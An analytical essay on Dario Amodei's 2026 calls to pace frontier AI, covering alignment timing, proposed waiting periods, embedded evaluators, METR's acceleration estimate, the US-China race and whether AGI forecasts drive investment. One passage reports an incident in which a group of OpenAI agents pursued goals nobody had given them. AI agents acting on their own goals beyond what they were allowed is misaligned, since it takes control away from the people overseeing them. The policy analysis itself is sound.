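Amodei has changed his mind about slowing down, but he argues that the 2023 letter was wrong because nobody could have done much with the time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. Slowing down to study their alignment, he writes, would have been like trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Today's models can do these things, so researchers can learn from them how alignment fails. He thinks that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

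This argument applies Anthropic's case for studying frontier models, made in *Core views*, to the timing of a pause. It is plausible, though limited. If alignment research went a tenth as fast in 2023 as it does now, a year's pause then would have allowed about as much of it as a five-week pause today.

But much of the work a slowdown requires does not depend on how capable the models are. Governments need years to negotiate treaties, train inspectors and find ways to verify what happens in a data centre, and they could have started in 2023. The letter had asked for shared rules and independent audits, yet more than three years later the lab employees complained that the tools for pacing did not exist. That preparation is a fairly good answer to Amodei's question of what anyone would have done with the time, and his own plan now depends on it.

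*阿莫迪的响指* (锦缎, 2026), a Chinese commentary on the essay, lists four things Amodei wants the time for: better day-to-day operations, alignment, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and testing. It argues that money can't shorten the time these take, so a larger safety budget would not be a substitute. That is too strong, since Anthropic is moving more engineers to safety and presumably expects them to help. Still, some of the work has to happen in order, since researchers can't test a fix before they have found the fault.

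Amodei's timing also requires a lab to notice when its models have become useful to study but are not yet dangerous. Bostrom's plan for a brief pause just before deployment depends on the same judgement. Anthropic has a threshold meant to give early warning of the risks from automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. If a careful lab and its evaluators can disagree about whether a warning threshold has been crossed, waiting for the ideal moment to slow down is risky.

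### What changed and what did not

| Premise | Amodei in January 2026 | Amodei by the end of November |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of progress | Smooth; AI might build its successor in one to two years | Drastically faster since the summer, mainly because AI helps to build AI |
| Danger from AI agents | A serious risk | A serious incident has happened |
| Coordination | Others would carry on | Rivals support pacing; the White House backs evaluators and a hotline with China |
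| Stopping altogether | Untenable | "Infeasible and undesirable" |
| Authoritarian states | Must not get there first | Must not get there first |

Amodei had predicted the change in speed in January, so anyone who accepted his forecast already had a reason to start preparing for a slowdown before the summer confirmed it. The incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents pursued goals that nobody had given them is a stronger reason, because it was new evidence about how such systems behave. It did little lasting harm, but Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months, more capable agents with similar faults could do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage. He urged every lab to act as if the incident had been its own.

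Coordination is the least settled of the three. Altman agreed with Amodei, and so did Musk, who days earlier had dismissed an Anthropic researcher's warning about extinction as a "psy op", according to 锦缎. Agreeing in public is easy, and the White House accord only encourages companies to act. But if fear of rivals drives the race, even weak signs of restraint matter, because each lab had no reason to offer to slow down when it thought the others never would.

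The two unchanged premises are hard to reconcile with the new conclusion. If authoritarian states would overtake democracies that stopped, they could also overtake democracies that slowed down too much. In a passage of the November essay reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, yet he wants an extra year or two. If the lead were nine months, American labs could slow down by 18 months without falling behind only if Chinese progress also slipped by at least nine months.

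Some of that slippage might happen by itself, since Chinese developers who train on American models' outputs would have less to copy. Amodei relies mainly on chip export controls and whatever agreement proves possible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

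Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this greatly underestimates the time required. He argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows, so a deal with China is probably necessary. The group would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. It would resume research only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without losing.

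The two sides disagree mostly about how long alignment will take. Chip controls and a domestic slowdown might provide enough time if it takes a year or two, but not if it takes ten. Neither side has strong evidence for its estimate, and Amodei's is more convenient for a company that intends to keep building.

### How much time the proposed limits would buy

In the second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei proposes a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and powers to pace the frontier. Under the speed limit, a company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially.

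The idea is to slow the feedback loop without banning AI from research altogether, since labs have used AI for years on tasks like filtering data. Anthropic will try a 14-day version voluntarily. It has also delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company wants the time mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and that no incident prompted the delay.

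Lifland estimated how far each measure would push back two of the AI Futures Project's milestones.

| Measure | Delay to a Superhuman AI Researcher | Delay to Top-Expert-Dominating AI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal waiting period of 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Anthropic's waiting period of 14 days, if kept up | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

He put the effect of the six-week training delay at only two or three days, though he thinks that is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's researchers keep working in the meantime, and the later run can use whatever they discover. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, since a company may lose a good deal of business by releasing a product late while the delay hardly changes when dangerous capabilities arrive.

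These are medians with wide uncertainty, from a group whose model had given less than a 4% chance to the acceleration METR reported. The estimate for the legal waiting period is also generous, because it assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. If each generation of AI depended completely on the one before, a 90-day wait would add a year over four generations. Lifland's delays are much shorter, probably because a lab can keep working with its previous model while it waits.

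Even five months is well short of the year or two that Amodei says would greatly reduce the risk. The rest of the delay would have to come from his fifth principle, which would let the government block models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. The length of that delay would depend on how strictly officials applied the principle. Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that companies may use for AI research. A cap would not require officials to judge how safe a model is, a judgment he thinks nobody can yet make without dispute.

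A few hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman and Brockman also say that OpenAI has taken a step similar to Anthropic's training delay with its own next flagship model, according to *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026). Anthropic's race to the top is supposed to produce this result. But one would also expect it if the same events had frightened both labs, and a few hours is hardly long enough for one to have copied the other.

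### Who should set the pace

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, believes that Amodei is sincere but objects to letting the head of the leading company design the rules. He argues that every part of the September plan suits Anthropic and that the company can revise any part that gets in its way. Amodei's worry led him to write the essay but not to delay going public.

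Karpf is particularly doubtful about embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them with the supervisors who work inside banks, but the government requires banks to have those supervisors and can punish a bank that misbehaves. Karpf expects that an evaluator who sits beside Anthropic's engineers and does similar work for a fifth of their pay will eventually apply for a job there. If the AI industry pays the evaluators properly, they depend on it for their income. Karpf compares this to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose the fraud at its client Enron.

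Amodei's November proposals partly answer Karpf's criticism that rules enforced by a government were missing. Every frontier company would have to have evaluators, and officials could block training runs as well as commercial releases. A federal law would mostly set a minimum that states could exceed, and companies that obeyed it would still be liable for harm caused by their carelessness. Amodei had already asked in September for governments to require evaluators, so Karpf's claim that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself was never quite fair. Whether Congress passes such a law and whether Anthropic's lobbyists support its details will be a better test than either essay.

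METR's assessment of Anthropic gives some evidence about how evaluators behave. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working there for eleven weeks, and that they held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, only free use of Anthropic's models. Unlike Arthur Andersen, it published a finding that embarrassed the company it was assessing, two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, and said that Anthropic's public risk report had understated how fast its research was accelerating. But because of Anthropic's redactions, outsiders have to take much of the assessment on trust.

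### What the leader gains

A slowdown that binds everyone tends to preserve the existing order, and Anthropic is at or near the top. The commentary by 锦缎 suspects that competitors would jointly ask for limits on their speed both because they see danger ahead and because the leaders want to make their lead permanent. It points out that the September essay came as Anthropic's growth was slowing before its stock market debut, when a company might want to present slowness as discipline. Evaluators could also work like a banking licence, reassuring customers in finance and medicine while making it harder for newcomers to compete. *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026) also treats pacing as a commercial question.

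Anthropic's interest is a good reason to examine the terms of any rule, but it doesn't make the danger less real. Some terms would favor Anthropic more than others. Audits and risk assessments are easier for a large company to afford than for a small one. A waiting period on significantly more capable models would first delay whichever company has the most capable model, giving its competitors time to catch up. Anthropic's own training delay doesn't bind its competitors, so it can't preserve a lead. Someone who thinks Amodei is protecting Anthropic's position should expect him to support audits and risk assessments and object to a waiting period, but so far he has proposed both kinds of rule.

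### Anthropic's doubled pace

In November, ABC News reported METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled. This seems to show that Amodei does not practise what he recommends, and it appears to support Giansiracusa's prediction from June.

The figure is rougher than the headlines suggest. According to Bot Mutiny, METR based it mainly on an index of benchmark scores, which gave a speed-up of 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. The estimate also applies only to well-specified tasks. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out growth in computing power as the cause and found no shortage of computing power or data holding the company back.

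METR's staff were at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and compared the previous year with earlier ones. Most of that year came before the September essay, and all of it came before the training delay. The estimate therefore shows how fast Anthropic was moving when Amodei called for a slowdown, which supports his first reason for wanting one. It can't show what the company did afterwards. A second assessment in spring 2027 could, if Anthropic lets METR publish the result.

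A company that has doubled its speed would have to lose six months of every year to return to its old pace, far more than the six-week delay. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Without AI's contribution, the company would move at about 1.2 times its old pace instead of twice. Limits on how labs use AI in research would therefore slow progress much more than postponing a training run would, and Anthropic has so far imposed only a 14-day limit on itself.

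### The case for going faster

Accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible, argue that a slowdown would delay cures, help China, and give officials and a few approved companies control over a technology that ought to spread widely. OpenAI accepts parts of this argument even while it calls for limits. Altman and Brockman write that competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. They also write that it is imperative to keep building smarter AI, which they say also helps defend against cyberattacks.

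The argument about cures is weaker against pacing than against a ban, because the delays are short. Even if AGI would end all deaths as soon as it arrived, the delay of 3.5 to 5 months in Lifland's estimate would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by about 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points. If the risk is 10%, the bottom of Amodei's range, that means removing 2 to 3% of it. The required reduction is smaller under more realistic assumptions about what AGI could cure and how soon. A delay that produced no safety work would still not be worthwhile, but one that produced modest progress on safety would be.

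China is a harder problem because the American lead, on Amodei's own figures, appears to be shorter than the slowdown he wants. Accelerationists can reasonably ask what happens when that lead runs out, while advocates of pacing can ask what winning would be worth if nobody controls the winning system. Secret progress can undermine a shared slowdown, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, so a slowdown shared with China would need inspectors in both Chinese and American data centres. The White House's agreement with Beijing so far provides for a hotline.

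The worry about concentrated power deserves more attention than the labs give it. A rule that only rich companies can satisfy would leave fewer companies in control of superintelligence, even unintentionally. One remedy is to apply the strictest limits only to the largest developers. A cap on research computing would do this almost automatically, since smaller companies would never reach it. Recursive self-improvement could also concentrate power. If one lab's models began to improve themselves much faster than everyone else's, competition would protect people only until that lab's lead became too large.

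## Whether believing in a race helps create one

What people believe about the race to AGI affects how fast they run it, though those who argue that someone will build AGI anyway tend to treat the race as a fixed fact. Forecasts that AGI is near bring money and staff to the labs, which speed up development. Faster development makes the forecasts look right and alarms rivals, who then raise more money.

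The strength of this loop depends on how much of the effect survives each step, so a single weak link is enough to keep it small. Suppose excitement about AGI brings a lab an extra $10 billion, and the links from money to speed, from speed to belief and from belief to more money each pass on half of the effect. The first trip round the loop brings in another $1.25 billion, and the total after many trips is about $11.4 billion. If each link passes on 90%, the total is about $37 billion.

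### From forecasts to money and staff

Anthropic published the prospectus for its public share sale on 26 October 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", which means getting AI to build its own successors, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Anthropic has raised $141 billion and has committed to roughly $800 billion of computing.

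Much of that money would probably have come by 2026 even if nobody had mentioned AGI. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the quarter before. At that level, revenue would take about 12 years to match the computing commitments, or just under two years if it kept growing by 45% a quarter. An investor who thinks AGI is a fantasy could still bet on some of that growth.

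Belief mattered more in the early years. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic expected AGI long before either company had much to sell, and their first backers had little besides that expectation on which to base their support. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) gives Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project, as a later example of AGI hype leading to new infrastructure. But data centres also run products that customers already pay for, so the hype can explain only part of the spending.

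The belief also attracts staff, including some who think the technology could kill them. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Anthropic's Evan Hubinger put the risk of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. His colleague Samuel Marks, speaking for himself, said that commercial pressure was one reason companies kept going. The same belief drives other people away. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* describes the stir when an Anthropic researcher quit, warning that the labs were "gambling with our lives". Nobody has measured how many of the labs' engineers would do similar work without these beliefs. Most probably would, since the pay is good and the problems are interesting. The most likely exceptions are people who joined to make AI safe.

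### From speed back to belief

In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described how much the company's research had sped up. Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, and engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025, Fortune (2026) reported. The increase in code overstates the increase in progress, and METR later put the overall speed-up at about twofold. METR also ruled out growth in computing power as the cause, which makes the link between money and speed weaker than it looks. Money still matters, because someone has to pay for the computers that run the copies of Claude doing the research.

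Faster progress then seems to confirm the forecasts. The scaling laws describe what happens if developers keep adding computing power, so investors who believe them help produce the predicted models by funding it. The forecasts can still be tested, because if larger models had stopped improving, the extra spending would have exposed the mistake sooner. Spending can bring AGI forward only if the methods work.

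AGI looks close partly because thousands of people acted on the belief that it was. This weakens the claim that AGI will arrive soon whatever any one lab does. Forecasts of AGI by 2028 usually assume that people will keep acting on that belief, so citing one as proof that restraint is useless is circular.

The link between one company's speed and its rivals' alarm is the strongest. Fear of DeepMind helped create OpenAI, and the leading American companies now watch one another's releases closely. Some of this would have happened in any profitable industry, because a company that loses customers to a better product has to respond, whether or not it expects superintelligence.

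### The national race

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) argues that the actual race to AGI is mainly between US-based companies. Many American politicians instead describe a race between the United States and China. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title.

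Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for American primacy in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He argued that superintelligence would determine who dominates the world, and that the Chinese Communist Party would eventually realize this and try to build it first. He therefore wanted the United States to spend trillions of dollars on computing and energy. He also argued that a healthy lead would make AI safer, because the country could give up part of it to spend more time on alignment, then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength.

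Rendall and colleagues find several gaps in this plan. Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent, but they argue that an American monopoly on it could also empower a dictator at home. He seems to assume that China would not attack before it lost the race, and that Washington could then pressure or disarm Beijing without unacceptable harm. He also assumes that an American government with the lead would use it to improve safety, and Rendall and colleagues doubt that the current government would.

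Another weakness is that the plan works best if China is slow to take AGI seriously, but a public campaign to win a contest for world domination is likely to make it do so sooner. The lead also has to be long enough to use for alignment work, and by Amodei's figures it is shorter than the extra time he wants for that work.

### Is China racing to AGI?

Rendall and colleagues concluded in October 2026 that China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and no public sign that Beijing is trying to reach superintelligence first.

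Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that China's AI+ Initiative, its main national AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through industry. It adds that in the Five-Year Plan released in March 2026, the government promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI, and that the government has made no concerted move to pool the country's computing power, which a state project on the American model would need. The last point is the most persuasive, because a government can leave its ambitions out of a published plan more easily than it can hide a vast data centre.

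There is also substantial evidence on the other side. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. Transformer counters that these companies have far less money, comparing the roughly $2 billion Zhipu has raised with the $13 billion Microsoft has put into OpenAI. But Zhipu is one of the smaller contenders, and Alibaba can pay for research out of its own profits. *The three main doctrines* also cites the Bank of China's announcement of a trillion yuan (about $140 billion) in investment and a Reuters report that Beijing had told AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons. The travel advice looks like at least a little of the secrecy that Rendall and colleagues don't see.

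The best objection is that China's intentions could change within a year, and its companies are already close behind. Aschenbrenner predicted that China would start racing once it understood the stakes, so showing that it isn't racing yet does not refute him. A rival 6 to 12 months behind could also overtake a country that stopped for two years, even if the rival never meant to race.

Still, it matters whether Chinese companies are racing or following, because an American slowdown would leave followers with less to copy but wouldn't slow racers. The available evidence suggests that China's companies are doing some of both, and that the government mostly wants useful products.

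### How companies shaped the idea

*When the Chips Are Down*, an April 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces how technology companies promoted the idea of a race with China. Transformer's article, by one of the four, draws on it. The paper's account begins in 2017, when China announced its goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. That year Altman told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that it was just a sales pitch.

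Companies have since used the race to argue for many different policies. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that rules on facial recognition could leave America behind. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website claiming that SB 1047, a Californian bill on safety testing, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on the AI Action Plan, and gave beating China as a reason to build data centres faster and loosen copyright rules. In May 2025 Altman asked senators for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down", as quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025).

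This is good evidence that companies found the idea useful, but weaker evidence that they created it. China did publish its plan in 2017, and American officials had their own reasons to worry about a powerful rival. The companies also used the race to argue for opposite policies, with Anthropic wanting to keep advanced chips out of China and Nvidia wanting to sell them there. Transformer's main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded some of the think tanks that shaped the Biden administration's approach, as the article discloses.

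The belief that AGI is near contributed to the national race under Biden, when officials came to think that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly and give the winner a lasting advantage. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how a general worry about misuse became a worry about China, which led to the chip controls of October 2022. Donald Trump's administration races for different reasons. His adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and several officials define winning as getting the world to use American technology. The government has also let Nvidia sell some advanced H200 chips to China, which it would be unlikely to do if it thought the first country to reach AGI would rule the world.

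Some signs suggest that talk of a race alarms Beijing. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a snowball effect in which American controls provoke Chinese retaliation, which leads to harsher controls. At a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, one Chinese participant said that the Action Plan's opening line about a race for "global dominance" made it very hard to argue for safety guardrails in China. That is a single anecdote, and the chip controls probably alarmed Beijing more than any speech did.

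### The German bomb and the missile gap

Mistaken races have happened before. *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) tells the stories of two people who helped start one. The physicist Leo Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret for six years because he feared what it could do. In August 1939, he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt to urge an American atomic programme. Daniel Ellsberg joined the RAND Corporation, a military think tank, in the late 1950s and worked on how to deter a surprise attack by Soviet missiles.

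| | German atomic bomb | Missile gap |
|---|---|---|
| What Americans believed | Germany was ahead in the race for a bomb | The Soviet Union would have several hundred long-range missiles by 1961 |
| What was true | Germany decided against a large programme in June 1942 | It had four, and the United States had about forty |
| When it became known | To some scientists by late 1944 | In secret in June 1961, in public that October |
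| Whether the programme stopped | No; the United States bombed Japan in August 1945 | No; the missile build-up continued |
| How much sooner the weapons came, in Belfield's estimate | Perhaps ten years | About five years |

The last row is guesswork. Belfield assumes, plausibly, that the United States would not have made such an effort without fearing a rival. But physicists in several countries already knew about fission, and the Soviet Union tested its first long-range missile before the United States did.

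Neither programme stopped, which is more worrying than the original mistakes. Belfield accepts that the scientists were arguably right to start, given what they knew, since a Nazi bomb would have been a disaster. But when it became clear that there was no German bomb, Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to resign, and officials threatened him with deportation to keep him quiet about his reasons. By then the project had thousands of staff, and the war with Japan gave it a new purpose. The missile gap was also useful in politics, and Belfield finds it unclear how far John F. Kennedy believed in it and how far he just used it against the Republicans. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* describes similar scares in later decades.

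The Soviet Union made the same kind of mistake about biological weapons. The United States announced in 1969 that it would give them up, and it did. Soviet leaders assumed the Americans would cheat on the treaty that followed, and built the largest biological weapons programme in history. If an American lab or the US government slows AI development and nobody can check, Chinese leaders may likewise assume the slowdown is a bluff.

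Two chosen cases can't show how often people imagine a race that isn't there. Readers of Belfield's essay pointed out that governments also underestimate rivals, and he agreed. For example, American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to take a decade to build an atomic bomb, but it took four years. Belfield offers his cases only as a warning to check whether a race is real.

The comparison also fails because anyone can test a model that a company has released, whereas nobody outside Germany could inspect its atomic programme in 1942. Those tests show several American labs within a few months of one another and Chinese labs not far behind, so the race between companies is real, unlike the missile gap. Belfield defined a sprint as spending 0.4% of US GDP in a year, or about $84 billion when he wrote. The race already meets that definition, since Anthropic's computing commitments alone would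 come to $100 billion a year if spread over eight years.

Public tests reveal less about the race between countries, because they don't show what governments plan or what labs' unreleased models can do. Even good public evidence does not always prevent a panic. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model in January 2025, American commentators called it a "Sputnik moment" and technology shares fell sharply. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites later analysis suggesting that simply extrapolating the scaling laws could have predicted the model's performance.

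### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's public offering made it easier to argue that forecasts of AGI serve the people who make them. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus on 1 June, and three days later published its account of AI that might soon build itself. The November offering raised about $81 billion. The Associated Press reported that the first day's trading valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, so news that raises the share price by 1% adds about $17.5 billion to the value of shareholders' stock.

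Belief in AGI probably raises the price of Anthropic's IPO, but nobody can say by how much. The valuation is about 26 times annualized third-quarter revenue, which is steep but not absurd for a company growing so fast. The technology blogger Gruber (2026) therefore went too far in September in arguing, in *Anthropic's IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy*, that the offering made sense only to people who believed Anthropic was about to win a race to a "godlike" superintelligence.

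Anthropic told investors that dramatically accelerated progress might be imminent. It also devoted 93 of its prospectus's 335 pages to risks, compared with 38 pages for SpaceX, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). It mentioned "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and admitted that its models might improve faster than its safety measures. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) calls these the wildest risk factors in the history of public offerings.

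Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down the danger because it mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. His criticism is fair, since the warnings are mild compared with Hubinger's figure of more than 10%, though they are extreme for a prospectus.

They are also weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe. Companies list every risk they can think of, because investors can sue over the ones they leave out. Amodei himself has warned that AI's profits, "literally trillions of dollars per year", will tempt leaders to play down the risks, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in January. A lab that sells shares has reason to present powerful AI as closer and less dangerous than it is.

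### Sincere forecasts and convenient ones

When people stand to gain from a belief, their testimony for it is less informative, but that does not make the belief false. Suppose you think there is a 30% chance that AGI is near. An expert with nothing to gain would say it is near 80% of the time if that were true and 20% of the time if it were false, so hearing it from that expert should raise your estimate to 63%. A chief executive who is raising money might say it 95% of the time if it were true and 85% of the time if it were false, so hearing it from the executive should raise your estimate only to 32%. Evidence the executive offers, such as test results that outsiders can repeat, still deserves the same weight as anyone else's.

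Forecasts from people outside the labs are one way to check whether short timelines come from commercial interest, and those forecasts differ. Patel came round to short timelines in the autumn, while the Forecasting Research Institute's experts had given much later dates in the spring. So commercial interest can't be the only reason for short timelines, but it may explain some of the gap between the labs' leaders and everyone else. Outsiders have interests too, since a dramatic forecast brings attention and a sceptic has a reputation to protect.

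Costly choices are another check on sincerity. Some of Anthropic's computing contracts require payment whatever the demand, while its customers can cut back quickly, so it would be badly hurt if it had overestimated growth. That suggests its leaders do expect rapid growth. But they are betting mostly with investors' money, and the computers would pay off even if AI were very useful but fell short of AGI. Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund soon after publishing his essay, and it now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, much of it in energy, chips and data centres. It can profit if AGI is near, but also if enough other investors come to think so. Resigning from a lab is better evidence of sincerity, especially when it means giving up shares.

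Even a large personal sacrifice shows only that someone is sincere. Ellsberg and a young colleague at RAND did not join its generous pension plan, because neither expected to live long enough to collect. They believed in a missile gap that did not exist. Belfield has heard people who work on AI risk give the same reason for not saving for retirement.

A forecast's accuracy can be tested only if the forecast could turn out to be wrong. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that in May, before the offering, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave a better than 60% chance that an AI model would fully train its own successor by the end of 2028. Outsiders will be able to check this if Anthropic and its rivals let them see how the models were trained. A single forecast at 60% proves little whether or not it comes true, but a series of forecasts made by the same people and scored by someone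 else would show whether the labs' leaders lean towards dates that suit them.
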